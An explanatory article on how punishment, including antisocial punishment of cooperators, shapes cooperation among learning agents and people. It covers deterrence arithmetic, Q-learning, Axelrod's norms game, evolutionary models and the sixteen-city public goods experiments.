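# Punishment, cooperation and unjust punishment among learning agents

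## How punishment changes the payoff of cooperating

In the study of cooperation, punishment is an action that lowers the payoff of another agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) in response to its behaviour, and usually lowers the punisher's own payoff too. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all studied punishment as a remedy for selfish behaviour, because an agent that expects to lose by exploiting others has a reason not to exploit them. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, date the economic analysis of punishment to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern revival to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. In that literature, the enforcer is normally a public authority that chooses a policy. Learning agents often start without such an authority, and learn by trial and error whether to cooperate, whether to punish, and whom to punish.

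### Two social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives a version with two prisoners in separate cells. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or implicate the other (defect).

| | B stays silent | B implicates A |
|---|---|---|
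| **A stays silent** | 1 year each | A serves 5 years, B none |
| **A implicates B** | A serves none, B 5 years | 3 years each |

Talking shortens A's sentence by one year if B stays silent and by two years if B talks. B faces the same choice, so both talk and serve three years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. In any dilemma of this kind, the selfish choice is called defection, and an agent that makes it is called a defector.

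A public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tests on language models, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and secretly decide how many to contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among all four, regardless of contribution, so each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) states that when the multiplier is above one but below the number of players, contributing nothing is the equilibrium for rational players, even though full contributions would leave all of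 them better off. Defectors in such games are usually called free riders.

A penalty can greatly increase cooperation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a model, Avalon-M1-Mini, through training on collective rewards. Without punishment, its average contribution to a public good peaked at 81% of the endowment at training step 100, fell to 31% by step 150 and had only partly recovered by step 200. With a punishment stage in the game, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

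### When cooperation pays

Suppose that defecting brings an agent an extra gain *g* over cooperating. Others punish it with probability *p* if it defects and with probability *q* if it cooperates, and each punishment costs it *F*. Compared with cooperating in a world without punishment, the agent can expect *g* − *pF* from defecting and −*qF* from cooperating. Cooperation pays when the second figure is the larger, which is to say when

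(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*.

The inequality is a simplification for comparing the cases that follow, and it does not come from any of them. It leaves out retaliation and the value of future dealings, and it treats all penalties as equal in size.

Let *g* = 2, the years a prisoner saves by talking when the other also talks, and let *F* = 5 and *p* = 0.6. If nobody punishes cooperators, the left side is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and cooperating is the better choice. If cooperators face punishment with probability *q* = 0.3, the left side drops to 1.5, and defecting is better again. The break-even point is *q* = 0.2. Punishing defectors twice as often as cooperators can therefore still fail to make cooperating the better choice.

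When *q* exceeds *p*, the left side is negative and punishment adds to the temptation to defect. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5, the payoff from defecting exceeds the payoff from cooperating by 3.5, compared with 2 without punishment. Doubling the penalty raises the difference to 5. The quantity (*p* − *q*)*F* measures normative pressure, which is how strongly expected punishment favours one behaviour over another. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) introduces the term and uses it for this pressure whichever behaviour it favours.

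Punishment is just if the punished agent defected or broke the rule in force, and unjust if it cooperated or complied. Unjust punishment is known as antisocial punishment in studies of people. Neither term implies that the rule itself is morally right or wrong.

Legal economists have a similar inequality. In the model of Polinsky and Shavell, a court may acquit a guilty person or convict an innocent one, and both errors weaken deterrence, a point they credit to a 1986 paper by Png. Deterrence depends on the gap between the fine an offender expects and the fine an innocent person expects. Mistaken acquittals narrow that gap by lowering the first, and mistaken convictions narrow it by raising the second. Mistaken convictions also discourage people from taking part in a useful activity, since they may be fined however well they behave. In the inequality above, raising *q* by 0.1 weakens deterrence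 exactly as much as lowering *p* by 0.1. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) showed that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than missing the guilty does for people who dislike risk, who weigh losses more heavily than gains, or who particularly mind wrongful convictions. A program that learns average rewards has none of these attitudes unless its designer builds them in, so weighting the two errors equally is a fair starting point for such programs, though it probably understates how much punishing the innocent weakens deterrence among people.

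Even when punishment falls on a real offender, it is excessive if it does more harm than it prevents, or if it continues when it changes nothing. In the four-player game above, one free rider reduces the group's total from 128 tokens to 116. A punishment that takes 15 tokens from the free rider and 5 from the punisher destroys 20, so it has to prevent at least two such rounds of free riding for the group to gain.

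### What the punisher gains

Suppose that punishing costs the punisher *c* but earns it a bonus *b* if the punishment is just, perhaps as a payment or a share of what the offender loses. An agent that can tell offenders apart gains *b* − *c* each time it punishes one, which is a profit if *b* exceeds *c*. An agent that cannot tell them apart incurs *c* every time but collects *b* only when its target is an offender. If offenders make up a share *x* of the population, it can expect *xb* − *c* per punishment, which is positive only when *x* exceeds *c*/*b*. With a cost of 3 and a bonus of 4, an agent that can identify offenders gains each time it punishes one, however rare they are, while an agent that cannot gains on average only if more than three quarters of the population are offenders.

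An agent that cannot tell offenders from non-offenders punishes both equally often, so *p* equals *q* and the normative pressure is zero. Where offenders are common, such an agent can still gain from punishing, even though its punishment deters nobody.

The same break-even share appears in the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to inspect. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call the ratio of inspection cost to reward the deterrence threshold. When the crime rate falls below this threshold, inspecting brings a net loss, so fewer inspectors inspect and crime rises until inspecting is profitable again, and the cycle repeats. At equilibrium the crime rate equals the threshold whatever the size of the penalty, because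 a harsher penalty only reduces the amount of inspection needed to deter crime. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that the penalty does affect crime in finite populations, where chance fluctuations eventually eliminate one behaviour or the other and high penalties make it more likely that crime is eliminated. Unlike the indiscriminate punisher above, their inspectors do not harm the innocent, since inspecting someone who has committed no crime lowers only the inspector's payoff.

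Without a bonus, *b* is zero and punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, while everyone benefits from having fewer defectors. An agent that enjoys this benefit without punishing is a second-order free rider. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) gives the standard formal set-up, in which a punisher contributes to the pot as a cooperator does and also fines each defector in its group, at a cost per defector. With three defectors in the group, the punisher ends up three punishment costs behind a cooperator that fined nobody, since both draw the same share of the pot. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how non-punishing cooperators then usually displace the punishers gradually, and once punishers are scarce, ordinary free riders can exploit the group again.

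*Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) points out that defectors who punish cooperators give up some payoff that other defectors keep, so unjust punishment has second-order free riders too. Why unjust punishment persists therefore needs as much explaining as why just punishment does.

One proposed remedy is a metanorm, a rule that those who fail to punish offenders should be punished too. But the same problem recurs, because someone must accept a lower payoff to enforce the metanorm, and Dasgupta and Musolesi note that this regress can continue indefinitely. Giving punishers a bonus avoids the regress but requires someone to decide which punishments deserve it.

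In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own interaction partner, while in third-party punishment the punisher took no part in the interaction it judges. A victim who punishes directly may get better treatment from the same partner next time, but according to *Normative Modules* (2024), third-party punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff and brings it no direct benefit. The paper also argues that groups that do sustain third-party punishment face an easier problem, because they only have to agree on whom to punish instead of persuading each agent to cooperate against its interest.

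### What learning adds

So far *p*, *q* and the share of offenders have been fixed numbers. Among learning agents they move, and the way they move depends on how the agents learn. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which actions followed by higher reward become more frequent. In its simplest form, Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward that the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and chooses the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used. Murphy writes the correction as

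Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + η [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ].

The reward *r* is what the agent has just received, including any fine. The new situation is *s′*, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest entry among the actions *a′* available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding *r* to γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) gives a new estimate, and subtracting the old entry from it gives the error. The learning rate η sets how much of the error the agent corrects in one update.

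Suppose an agent's entry for defecting is 2. It defects, gains 2, pays a fine of 5, and the game ends. The reward is −3 and the error is −5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the entry falls to 1.5. Over many such games, the entry drifts towards the average reward for defecting, *g* − *pF*, while the entry for cooperating drifts towards −*qF*. These averages are the two sides of the deterrence condition. The update doesn't depend on why the agent was fined, so a fine for cooperating discourages cooperation as effectively as a fine for defecting discourages defection.

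Agents learn more slowly from delayed consequences. Murphy gives an example with three situations in a row and a reward of 1 at the end, using a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After the first run, only the last situation has a positive estimate in the table. The estimate for the situation before it reaches 0.9 after the second run, and the estimate for the first reaches 0.81 after the third. Similarly, a fine that arrives several steps after an offence lowers the estimated value of the offence only after repeated runs. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates, but the principle is the same.

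An agent that always took the best-looking action would never discover that another was better, so it also needs to explore by trying random or untried actions to see what they bring. A common way to do this is the ε-greedy rule, which *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) sets out formally. The agent picks at random among all its actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. With two actions and ε at 0.2, it takes the worse-looking one a tenth of the time.

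Exploration weakens deterrence. Designers often start the exploration rate ε high and lower it during training. If punishers at first act entirely at random, they punish defectors and cooperators alike half the time, so *p* equals *q* and no penalty favours cooperation. Defection still brings its gain, so the rewards favour defection. Suppose the punishers then learn to tell the groups apart perfectly but keep exploring, and that each action meets one potential punisher. They fail to punish a defector with probability ε/2 and punish a cooperator with probability ε/2, which leaves a pressure of (1 − ε)*F* towards cooperation. With the earlier figures, *F* = 5 and *g* = 2, cooperation becomes the better choice only once ε falls below 0.6.

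What each agent learns also depends on what the others currently do. In independent Q-learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which changes as they learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can shift even when its own behaviour and the rules of the game don't, and that the guarantees that a lone learner will settle on the right answer no longer hold. Suppose punishers begin by punishing cooperators with probability 0.3 and later lower this to 0.1. With the earlier figures, cooperating was at first worth −1.5 and defecting −1, but cooperating is now worth −0.5 and is the better choice. An agent that has already given up cooperating may be slow to notice, because it cooperates only when it explores.

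An agent improves its estimate for "punish a defector" only when it meets a defector and punishes it, and until it has learned to do so, it punishes only by chance. With ε at 0.2, an agent in a thousand encounters would punish a defector about fifty times if defectors make up half the population, but only about twice if they make up 2%. If cooperation spreads quickly, agents may therefore never learn whom to punish.

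Three questions apply to each case below: whom the agents punish, what the punisher gains, and what happens to enforcement during training once offenders become rare or the punishers themselves change.

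## Models of punishment under imitation and simple learning

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which agents choose whether to defect and whether to punish others for defecting. Each agent has fixed traits and does not learn from experience. The traits of the agents that earn most become more common in the next generation, which can represent either biological inheritance or people imitating whoever does well. Most later models of punishment work similarly. Models in which each agent learns from its own rewards are more recent.

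### Axelrod's norms game

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's simulation and ran it for much longer than he could. Twenty agents each have two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. When an agent has a chance to defect, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, the probability that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* and defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. Each agent that sees the defection punishes the defector with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

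| Event | Agent affected | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | Defector | +3 |
| | Each of the 19 others | −1 |
| Punishment | Defector | −9 |
| | Punisher | −2 |
| Metapunishment | Witness that failed to punish | −9 |
| | Metapunisher | −2 |

Metapunishment occurs only in a second version of the game. In both versions, each agent has four chances to defect per generation. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change a copy's traits.

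If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector gains 3 and loses, on average, 19 × 9 × *S*, or 171*S*. But agents spread by doing better than their rivals, so harm to the rivals also helps the defector. Each rival loses 1 from the defection and, on average, 2*S* from punishing it. The defector therefore gains 4 − 169*S* relative to each rival, so defecting gives an advantage only when *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Full vengefulness would deter nearly all defection.

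Vengefulness does not last, however, because punishing lowers the punisher's own score, while the deterrence benefits everyone. Punishing a single defector can improve the punisher's relative position, since the defector loses 9 and the punisher only 2. But an agent that punishes many defectors falls behind agents that don't punish. Vengefulness then declines, boldness rises, and the norm collapses. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and saw three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm usually collapses. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

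### The metanorm and its long-run collapse

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which an agent that sees a defection and does not punish it risks a penalty from each of the other 18 agents. They notice the lapse with the same probability *S* and punish it with the same vengefulness that they apply to defectors. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs of 100 generations. In Galan and Izquierdo's 1,000 runs, it almost always held after 100 generations but usually collapsed as the runs continued towards a million.

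The collapse begins when defection has become rare. A witness that ignores a defection avoids the loss of 2 from punishing it but, if everyone else is fully vengeful, can expect to lose 18 × 9 × *S*, or 162*S*. Ignoring smaller effects on rivals' payoffs, leniency is therefore better when *S* is below about 1.2%. Agents with very little boldness defect only when hardly anyone could see them, so hardly anyone can see a witness that ignores the defection either. Lenient agents do slightly better, and average vengefulness falls, which lowers the expected penalty for leniency. At a vengefulness of one half, the threshold rises to 2.5%. Agents become more and more lenient, then bolder, until the norm is gone.

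Chance can have the same effect when lenient agents have no advantage. While nobody defects, vengeful and lenient agents earn the same, so their proportions drift at random. If vengefulness happens to be low when defections reappear, selection moves the population towards collapse of the norm. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed sooner when they cut the mutation rate by a factor of ten, because defecting mutants then appeared less often and the population could drift for longer between defections.

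Other settings also changed the outcome. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 per round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both what metapunishers lose and the penalty they impose by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs of up to 200,000 generations. With the larger gain, agents gain by defecting at values of *S* up to 11/169, or 6.5%, so they continue to commit offences that others can see, and lenient witnesses continue to get caught. A larger gain from defecting can thus help a norm last longer, at least when there is a metanorm.

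Axelrod gave each agent one trait for both punishing defectors and metapunishing, which means punishing agents who fail to punish. This avoided an endless regress in which each level of punishment needs another level to enforce it. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last if these were separate traits, because agents that obeyed the norm and left its enforcement to others would do better than the enforcers.

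### Stable punishment of any behaviour

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) gives a more general argument, based on "moralistic" strategies, which follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. A simplified calculation shows why such a strategy can be stable. Suppose that following the rule lowers an agent's payoff by *k*, that each punishment lowers the target's payoff by *F* and the punisher's by *c*, and that the other *n* − 1 members are all moralists. An agent that breaks the rule avoids losing *k* but loses (*n* − 1)*F*. An agent that obeys but refuses to punish an offender avoids losing *c* but also loses (*n* − 1)*F*. Neither can spread if (*n* − 1)*F* is larger than both *k* and *c*. With ten members and *F* = 5, the moralists can enforce any rule that lowers a follower's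 payoff by less than 45.

The calculation contains no term for the rule's effect on the group. Moralists who enforce a rule to contribute to a common pot keep cooperation stable, but if the rule is to contribute nothing, they punish contributors and keep defection just as stable. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) likewise found that norms can persist in a stable equilibrium even when they lower the payoffs of both the individual and the group. Stability depends on the size of the penalty and the number of punishers, whereas the justice of punishment depends on whom they punish. An observer who knows only that a group punishes reliably and that its members obey cannot tell whether they are cooperating.

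The fact that a strategy is stable once common does not explain how it becomes common. A lone moralist among nine non-punishing defectors would have to punish all nine without help, which would lower its payoff by 9*c*. Punishment can spread from such a start if the punisher itself gains more from the extra cooperation than it loses by punishing. But Henrich and Boyd (2001), citing Boyd and Richerson, add that punishment then cannot spread beyond a modest frequency, because second-order free riders do better than the punishers.

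Modest punishment may be enough, however. In the simulations of *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, agents punish only some of the time, and free riders can respond by cooperating. In one run with groups of five, each agent's probability of punishing a free rider rose from 0.1 to about 0.2. At 0.2, the chance that at least one of the other four would punish was 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Agents can also share the burden by punishing cheaters collectively, as in a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles that Scientific American's *punishing cheaters* describes.

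Retaliation makes full cooperation harder to sustain. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* let retaliation evolve along with punishment. Punishment could still raise cooperation, but it could not keep everyone cooperating once mutations occurred.

### Models that allow punishment of cooperators

Many models rule out unjust punishment from the start. Axelrod's agents can punish defectors and witnesses who fail to punish them, but not an agent whose only act was to cooperate. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, restrict punishment similarly in a public goods game with groups of four and a multiplier of 1.6. An agent that contributed more than another spends *k* tokens on punishing it for each token of the difference, and each token spent takes three from the target. An agent cannot punish one that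 contributed more. Hetzer and Sornette based this rule on data from human players, and acknowledge leaving out the cases where people punished higher contributors.

Their agents began with no cooperation and no punishment. When agents adjusted their tendency to punish only after contributing at least as much as the others and earning no more than them, *k* evolved to about 0.2, which matches the human average. At that value, punishment by each higher contributor takes 0.6 tokens from a low contributor for every token of difference in their contributions. Withholding a token saves 0.6, since contributing it would have returned 0.4. Punishment by a single higher contributor can therefore cancel the gain from contributing less than that agent. The model explains how strongly people punish free riders, but it cannot explain why some people punish cooperators, because its agents cannot punish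 them.

David Rand and colleagues removed this restriction in a 2010 model in which agents interact and compete only with their neighbours. In earlier models of this kind, punishment and cooperation could evolve together. In the 2010 model, evolution could also favour punishing cooperators, and costly punishment then no longer promoted cooperation.

In a hypothetical example with two neighbours, cooperating lowers a neighbour's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, while punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 6.

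| | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | −1 | 3 | Defector, by 4 |
| Only the cooperator punishes | −2 | −3 | Cooperator, by 1 |
| Both punish | −8 | −4 | Defector, by 4 |

Without punishment, the defector earns more than the cooperator, so its neighbours copy it. If only the cooperator can punish, the cooperator earns more, and cooperation and punishment spread together from the edges of cooperative clusters. If the defector can punish too, the penalties cancel out and the defector regains its original lead. Both agents are worse off than before, but a strategy spreads here if it earns more than its neighbours. Defectors that punish cooperators can therefore stop cooperative clusters from growing.

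How a model represents strategies may also matter. According to *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, the studies of antisocial punishment assumed discrete strategies, so a single mutation could turn a non-punisher into a full punisher. The paper's own model lets the tendency to punish change in small steps, which might lead to a different outcome. But when the model's agents were fixed as antisocial punishers, neither cooperation nor punishment of defectors evolved.

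Other researchers have looked for conditions under which cooperation survives anyway. One is optional participation, in which agents can stay out of the game for a small, safe income. When free riders ruin their groups, agents leave, and cooperators can start again in small groups. Even in the optional game, however, punishment stops increasing cooperation once every type of agent can punish every other type. Julián García and Arne Traulsen showed in 2012 that cooperation recovers if agents who stay out can neither punish nor be punished.

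Reputation can make it benefit an agent to punish justly. Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen found in 2012 that if agents know how others have behaved, cooperation and punishment aimed only at defectors can evolve together even when both start out rare. Opportunists cooperate with agents known to punish defectors and exploit everyone else, but they have no reason to cooperate with an agent known to punish cooperators. Prior commitments can also protect just punishment. In a 2016 model by The Anh Han, agents can agree before an interaction that whoever breaks the agreement will owe compensation, and punishment of defectors then prevails even though defectors can punish cooperators. Reputation requires reliable information about past behaviour, and commitments require a means of enforcing agreements. Experiments have found that people do punish cooperators, so a model cannot just assume that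 they don't.

### Q-learners with automatic punishment

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn individually instead of copying successful neighbours. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. Each agent's Q-table has a row for every possible number of cooperators in its neighbourhood, itself included, and a column for each action.

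Only cooperators punish, and they do so at random rather than by choice. In each round, a cooperator punishes all its defecting neighbours with probability 0.2, losing *c* for each, and every punished defector loses *p*. The punishment is always just, and learning can weaken it only if agents stop cooperating.

Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishers lost little of their own payoff, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty increased. When they lost a lot, weak penalties almost eliminated cooperation and left the population worse off than with no punishment. For example, when punishers lost 0.4, cooperation fell towards zero with penalties of 0.6 to 0.62 but recovered to a high level with only slightly stronger penalties, from 0.63 upwards.

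The payoffs explain most of this pattern. If *m* of an agent's four neighbours cooperate, the immediate advantage of cooperating over defecting is

0.2*pm* − 0.2*c*(4 − *m*) − 0.4.

The first term is the fine that a defector can expect, the second is the expected cost of having to punish, and the last is the gain from defecting. With a penalty of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.525, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.4 when four neighbours cooperate and by about 0.1 when three do, but worse by 0.21 when two do and by 0.82 when none do. Cooperation is therefore the better choice inside a cluster of cooperators but not among defectors, where a cooperator has to punish more offenders. Learners that also value future rewards are somewhat more tolerant of defecting neighbours. In the simulation, agents eventually came to prefer cooperation whenever their neighbourhood contained at least two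 cooperators, counting themselves.

With the same settings, Zhao and colleagues saw cooperation take over in one run and die out in another. At first the agents learned to defect in every situation. If a few compact clusters of cooperators survived this phase, they grew and merged; otherwise, defection became almost universal. When Zhao and colleagues slowly raised the cost of punishing and then lowered it again, cooperation did not return at the cost at which it had disappeared. Restoring an earlier penalty or cost may therefore fail to restore the earlier level of cooperation.

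### Learning whether to punish

In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also placed agents on a grid, but let them choose between cooperating, defecting, and cooperating while punishing defectors. A punisher loses 0.1 for each defecting neighbour and reduces that neighbour's payoff by 0.5. Punishing therefore never brings a higher immediate reward than cooperating without punishing.

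Among pure Q-learners, punishers almost disappeared early on, before defection had spread. Defectors then gained ground, and some cooperators turned to punishing. This stopped defection from spreading further but came too late to reverse it, and defectors still outnumbered cooperators at the end.

Moderate numbers of conformists, which copy the majority of their neighbours, helped cooperation. With no conformists, defectors overtook cooperators once the reward for exploiting a cooperator exceeded about 1.2, where mutual cooperation pays 1. When conformists made up 40% of the population, this happened only above about 1.6. The conformists held cooperative clusters together while Q-learners at the edges punished defectors. At 80%, conformists also formed clusters of punishers that rarely bordered defectors, and overall cooperation fell to its lowest level.

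*Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008) compares short-sighted learners with learners that estimate how others will react. Each agent has a probability of cooperating and a probability of punishing a defection, and it adjusts both in the direction that raises its reward. Short-sighted agents learn not to punish, because punishing lowers their reward immediately and any benefit comes only after another agent has changed its behavior. Without punishment, they have no reason to cooperate.

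Foresighted agents estimate how much a punishment will change the target's future behaviour and what that change is worth to them. Suppose that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and makes the target 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in every later round. If the punisher gains 3 whenever the target cooperates, it gains an extra 0.3 per round on average and makes up the loss after four rounds. In the simulations of 't Hoen and colleagues, foresighted agents sustained cooperation without any bonus for punishing in groups of more than 250, at which point the computer ran out of memory. This required all the agents to be foresighted and each to observe what at least some others did.

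The CWI researchers also defined a "spite" version, in which punishing one defection harms everyone in the group, including cooperators and the punisher itself. Such collective penalties weaken the link between an agent's own choice and its punishment. Suppose the whole group is penalized once whenever anyone defects. In a group of ten, if each of the other nine agents cooperates 90% of the time, all nine cooperate in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of rounds. In the other 61%, an agent is penalized whatever it does, so cooperating reduces its expected penalty by only 39% of the full amount. That share grows as the others cooperate more, so collective punishment is better at preserving cooperation than at starting it.

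### A fixed taste for punishing

An agent without foresight could still keep punishing if it found punishment rewarding in itself. In *The Coevolution of Punishment and Prosociality Among Learning Agents* (2009), Fiery Cushman and Owen Macindoe studied how punishment and helpful behaviour evolve together. A target that can learn may stop offending, which makes punishment worthwhile, but a punisher that can learn may give up before that happens.

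MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, tested whether evolution keeps theft or punishment flexible. Their agents are Q-learners that can steal and can punish theft. Agents reproduce according to the objective rewards they collect, but they learn from a subjective reward that evolution can change, so punishing can become subjectively rewarding even when it lowers their objective reward. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong to unlearn. They also evolved a weak bias against stealing, so they could quickly learn to steal from victims that did not punish. An experiment with human participants found a similar pattern.

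A worked example shows when such stubbornness is worthwhile. Each theft takes 2 from the victim, and each act of punishment takes another 1. A short-sighted victim learns that punishing brings −1 and doing nothing brings 0, so it stops punishing unless the thief stops stealing first. An inner reward of 2 for punishing raises the value of punishing to 1, so the victim never gives up. Now suppose that the thief has 100 opportunities to steal and that a thief able to learn stops after ten punished thefts. Against such a thief, a victim that always punishes loses 30 in all, compared with 200 for one that never punishes. Against a thief that cannot learn, the losses are 300 and 200. Always punishing is therefore the better policy only if more than 37% of thieves can learn.

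A victim that could tell the two kinds of thief apart would do better still, by punishing only those that learn. But it would have to find out which kind it faced by punishing, and a persistent thief could teach it that punishing is useless. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, describe the same trade-off for both thieves and victims. Flexibility lets an agent adapt to different opponents, but it can lead the agent to learn behaviour that benefits the opponent.

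The evidence therefore favours a fixed taste for punishment over short-sighted learning when offenders learn readily, but not over every kind of learning. The foresighted agents studied at CWI revert to the best immediate response when others appear to have stopped adapting, so they don't go on punishing, at a loss, an agent that will not change. A resolute punisher does go on, and its punishment becomes excessive. A taste that is fixed for one agent's lifetime may also change in the population over generations. If theft disappeared, resolute and lenient agents would earn the same, and the taste could drift away as vengefulness did in Axelrod's game. Flexible thieves may help to prevent this, because they keep testing their victims and exploit those that have stopped punishing.

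## Human groups that punish their own cooperators

People have punished cooperators in every society where researchers have looked for it. About 20% of punishment in experiments falls on a group's most cooperative members, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*. Economists had recorded the punishment of cooperators by 1992 but paid it little attention until Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, compared students in 16 cities from Boston to Muscat.

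### One game in sixteen cities

The 1,120 participants were undergraduates of similar age and background, and most did not know each other. They played the four-player public goods game introduced earlier, anonymously and on computers, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each group member.

The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, each player saw what the others had contributed and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. Targets did not find out who had punished them.

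Herrmann and colleagues called a punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This definition covers more than the punishment of cooperators, because it includes one free rider punishing another who gave the same small amount.

The cities differed little in how harshly people punished free riders, but greatly in antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less than they had, and very little on antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, and in some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

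The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for half of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, but when punishment was allowed they contributed about eight tokens less. Across all 16 cities, those with more antisocial punishment strongly tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no statistically clear difference in the other five, although comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase. Average earnings in the punishment game differed by more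 than 250 percentage points between the highest-earning city and the lowest.

### How punishing contributors protects free riders

Antisocial punishment can undo even a strong deterrent, as an example using the Boston figure shows. Suppose three members of a group contribute everything and the fourth is choosing between contributing 20 tokens and none. Contributing nothing saves 20 × 0.6 = 12 tokens. If each of the others then spends 2.74 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 3 × 2.74 × 3, or about 24.7 tokens, and contributing is clearly better. Now suppose the same three players would also spend 1.5 tokens each on punishing a fourth member who contributes everything. The contributor would lose 13.5 tokens, only 11.2 fewer than the free rider. This difference is smaller than the 12 tokens saved by contributing nothing, so free riding is now slightly better, even though free riders still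 lose almost twice as much to punishment.

The students' reactions fit this account. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their next contribution by less after receiving a point of punishment (a rank correlation of −0.87). Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?* that in 12 of the 16 cities, players who received antisocial punishment did not go on to contribute less. Players didn't know who had punished them, so these victims may have assumed that a more generous player had done it and that they deserved it. Antisocial punishment seems to have reduced cooperation mainly by giving free riders less reason to change.

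It is harder to say whether low contributions or antisocial punishment came first. Students in cities that later spent heavily on antisocial punishment already contributed little in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had punished anyone. They may have expected trouble or been less cooperative to begin with. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied the proportion of cooperators directly and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. This makes it less likely that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment, though results from a two-player game may not apply well to groups.

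Herrmann and colleagues also compared the results with national surveys and found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations across a few student samples, and they may not reflect fixed differences in how much people like to punish. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, ran single-round games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey and found little difference in antisocial punishment. Americans and Britons still contributed more, mainly because they expected others to contribute more. With only one round, nobody could take revenge for an earlier punishment, so part of the gap between cities in the ten-round game may have developed during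 play.

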